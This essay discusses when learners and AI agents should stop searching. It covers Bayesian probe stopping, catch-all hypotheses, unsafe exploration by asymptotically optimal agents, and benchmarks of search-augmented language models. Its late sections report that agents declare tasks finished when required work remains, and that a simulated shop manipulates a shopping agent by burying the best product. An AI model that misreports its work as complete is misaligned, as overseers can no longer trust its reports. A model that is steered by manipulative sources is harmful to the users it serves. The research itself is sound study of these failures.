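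$$p_n=\frac{0.05\times 0.8^n}{0.05\times 0.8^n+0.95}$$

| Failed probes so far | Probability that the region exists | Value of the next probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0 dollars |
| 1 | 4.0% | 8.1 dollars |
| 2 | 3.3% | 6.5 dollars |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5.2 dollars |
| 4 | 2.1% | 4.2 dollars |

The company should make up to four probes and stop if they all fail. Planning several probes ahead doesn't change this, because each failure makes the next probe worth less. When the company stops, it still gives the region a probability of about 2.1%, and it should start again if the price of a probe falls to 4 dollars.

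The answer depends on the initial 5%, which did not come from any data.

| Initial probability | Failed probes before stopping | Probability on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 4 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 7 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 17 | 2.2% |

A probe's value equals its cost when the probability is 2.5%, so every company in the table stops just below that. They end up with nearly the same belief, even though one of them never ran a probe, so you can't tell from the final probability alone whether a company ran 17 failed probes or none.

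The 20% is an assumption too. If all the probes are in English and the region is in Portuguese, the probes can't find it, and four failures should leave the probability at 5%. The rule of three needs no prior, but it only puts an upper limit on how common surprises could be and doesn't show whether looking for more is worth the money. Late in a search, verifier errors can also make an apparent discovery worth much less than 1,000 dollars.

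### Probabilities for things nobody has described

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that a list of hypotheses should include a catch-all, the hypothesis that all the others are false. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* uses the catch-all to model reasoning by elimination, in which scientists rule out theories until one is left. They are entitled to accept the remaining theory only if the catch-all is improbable.

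Savage, who restricted his own theory to small worlds, defended a "something else" hypothesis in a discussion with the statistician George Barnard. According to remarks reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), he thought it workable as long as one could say in good faith that it was rather improbable. Barnard's main objection, in a debate with Dennis Lindley reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2017), was that the probability of this hypothesis, ε, could be almost anything. Because all the probabilities must add up to one, he argued, ε affects every other probability, so results from different experiments are no longer comparable. Lindley replied that ε does not change how the remaining probability is divided among the named hypotheses, unless ε is one.

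Lindley's reply is good enough for choosing among named hypotheses, but it doesn't help the company decide whether to keep probing, because the value of a probe depends directly on ε.

The company also cannot dismiss unlikely theories in the catch-all. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) argue in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* that even very implausible alternatives can matter. Suppose the catch-all covers two theories. One has 99% of the catch-all's probability and gives the observed data a chance of one in a million, while the other has 1% and gives them a chance of one half. Ignoring the second theory would make the data seem about 5,000 times less likely under the catch-all than they are.

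The philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn describe the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. This avoids false precision, but it can leave the decision open. If the company will say only that ε is between 1% and 20%, the right number of failed probes before stopping could be anywhere from 0 to 11.

History might narrow the range. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly adopted theories that their predecessors failed to think of, even though those theories fit the earlier evidence as well as the ones accepted at the time. Today's scientists are therefore probably missing some too, which Stanford calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Anjan Chakravartty objected that the problem is a "red herring" that adds nothing important to the older argument that most past theories turned out to be false.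 In *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (2009), Magnus replied that it does add an explanation of why science falls short when it does.

The company could use its own history in the same way. If one of its five past audits turned up an unforeseen kind of mail, the formula used earlier for option B gives a probability of 2/7, or 29%, that the next audit will too. That would justify up to 13 failed probes. But if the company counts 20 audits at similar companies, again with one surprise, the probability is 2/22, or 9%, which justifies only up to 7. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* raises a similar difficulty for Stanford's argument, objecting that it fails to define the domains to which it applies. Sterpetti and Bertolaso (2018) conclude in *The Pursuit of Knowledge and the Problem of the Unconceived Alternatives* that nobody can set such probabilities objectively,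 because nobody knows what the space of alternatives looks like.

We can sometimes rule out an alternative without having thought of it. Muntean (2025) argues that some unconceived alternatives to one theory would be inconsistent with the empirical constraints on another. The lower bound for the Fourier transform is a mathematical example, because it excludes small linear circuits that nobody has designed.

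### Making room for a discovery

A learner also needs a way to revise its beliefs when a new possibility does come into view. Bayes' rule can't do this, because it only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed keeping the old possibilities in the same proportions:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

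Suppose the company believes that 60% of fraud uses fake invoices, 30% fake parcel notices and 10% lotteries. It then learns that criminals can clone the voices of relatives, and gives this new type 20%. The other three fall to 48%, 24% and 8%.

The main objection is that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. If the criminals who clone voices used to run lotteries, lottery fraud should lose more than its share of probability. A defender can reply that the company first makes room for voice cloning, keeping the old proportions, and then applies Bayes' rule to whatever else it has learned. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to discoveries that rule out an old possibility.

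The two-step reply is sound, but the rule determines neither the 20% nor the chance of a further discovery. Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and showed how to infer such beliefs from choices. For example, a company that pays 5 dollars for a probe with a 20% chance of finding the region, if it exists, must think that the region's probability times its value is at least 25 dollars. The company's choice doesn't show that this belief is reasonable.

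### The danger of exploring forever

A learner could try to avoid these difficulties by never giving up on anything. Theorists call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could generate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current position. AIXI has no such guarantee, but some other agents do. One that uses Thompson sampling meets a weaker version of the standard, on average over time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that such guarantees are dangerous.

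Suppose an agent has tried some course of action three times and gained nothing. Some possible environment matches everything it has observed but gives the maximum reward forever after a fourth try. Without that fourth try, the agent would stay far from optimal in that environment. Since the guarantee covers every computable environment, the agent has to try a fourth time, and by the same argument a fifth and a sixth. It ends up trying every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

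If one of those courses of action has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent's chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, that limit is 37% after 1,000 tries and about 0.005% after 10,000. The agent is therefore certain to be destroyed eventually, unless it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer harm itself. A destroyed agent still satisfies the guarantee, since it can achieve nothing better from its position.

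The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Otherwise the agent could stick to that course and stop exploring. The result also concerns an unlimited future and doesn't specify when the disaster would happen. Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. This assumption is reasonable for a spam filter that tests new rules on copies of old mail, but not for a robot that could fall down a staircase and be damaged beyond repair.

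A Bayesian agent can reasonably stop exploring even when a better option may exist. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one option always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing until an unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to that step never coming. Early on, the agent should try the second option. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the option will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. With future rewards discounted by 10% per step, another try gives up about 0.05 for an expected gain of at most about 0.005. The agent therefore stops, although the second option might have paid twice as much forever.

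Other remedies make exploration safer. An agent can practise in a simulation, or take only actions from which it can probably return. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more often it hands over control. Because it starts with only a finite amount to learn, the probability that it hands over control falls towards zero, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

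Mentee's test environment was a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 simulations, Mentee did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it let the mentor choose about 7% of its moves.

Mentee can still enter a trap while following its own plan if it generalizes badly from what it has learned. The guarantee is also limited by how good the mentor is. If the mentor never enters some part of the domain, Mentee may never find out what is there.

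### How search agents decide that they have enough

Language models that look things up make a smaller version of the same decision. For each question, the model can search again, answer, or respond that it has no answer.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, and a model that applied it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. But text can be sufficient in this sense and still be wrong, so further searching might improve the answer.

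Models often answered without sufficient context, and were right 35–62% of the time, partly from memory and partly by guessing. They also declined to answer less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the model's confidence with a label for whether the context was sufficient than by using confidence alone.

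Later research found that some agents search for too long. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a mixture of answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Searching raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy levelled off at about seven searches, while the cost kept rising. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that found the correct answer at step 7 and then ran more than ten further searches. Training may encourage unnecessary searches because, as *SAAS* (2026) points out, a reward for the final answer gives no signal about whether a search was necessary.

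Agents also stop too early. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) tested for both errors with a program that checks whether the retrieved text supports each fact a question requires. An agent with 3 billion weights used its whole search budget on 78–88% of questions. An agent with 7 billion weights almost always stopped on its own, but on 51–79% of questions it did so before the program found support for every fact. On one benchmark, forcing it to keep searching on 511 such questions raised its accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%.

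Larger agents make this mistake on longer tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished when required work remained. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for complete lists, such as all small countries that meet certain health criteria. When an agent stops finding countries, it has to judge whether there are no more or it has missed some. The best agent at the time answered 66% of questions exactly right, and on another 10% it gave a complete answer but added wrong items.

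The order in which a source presents its contents can make stopping early much worse. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5.6 Sol to buy the best of 2,112 products in a simulated online shop. It succeeded in 90% of attempts when the shop was neutral. When the shop promoted other products and buried the best one, it failed all 50 times, always stopping on the first of 88 pages of results. Stopping after a few acceptable products is sensible if the first page is a fair sample, but this shop had arranged the page to promote other products. Requiring the agent to define the customer's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying raised its success rate to 80%.

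Even an agent that judges its evidence correctly may not act on that judgement. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. The agents called its results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only 1 of 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory. Telling smaller models they had eight actions mostly made them wait until the eighth to answer, and raising the limit to 16 made them wait until the sixteenth.

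Stopping earlier also has a downside, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. *BAGEN* (2026) found that ending a run as soon as the model predicted failure saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs fail, each failed run costs $1, and stopping early saves 40% of that cost but loses 30 successes. This saves $200, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about $7.

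Zhang and colleagues' remedy was a rule outside the model that forced an answer after five consecutive useless results. The rule raised success with the broken tool for every model they tested, and the stopping point no longer depended on the budget. But they chose five for tools that recovered after at most three failures. With a tool that takes longer to recover, the rule can make the agent give up just before the search would have worked.
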